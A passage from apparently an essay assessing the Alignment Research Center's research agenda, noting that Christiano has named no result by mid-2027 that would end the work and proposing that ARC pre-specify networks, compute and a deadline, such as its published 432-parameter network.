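The second test would measure progress on the first goal, and the third would give evidence about all three goals if the model had been trained on real text. Christiano has not said which result by mid-2027 would make the Alignment Research Center (ARC) stop. ARC's 2026 overview calls continued failure to find good toy examples a red flag but gives no deadline. ARC could make both statements easier to check by naming the networks, the computing budget and a date in advance. The 432-parameter network would be a natural choice, since ARC has already published it and the standard for success.
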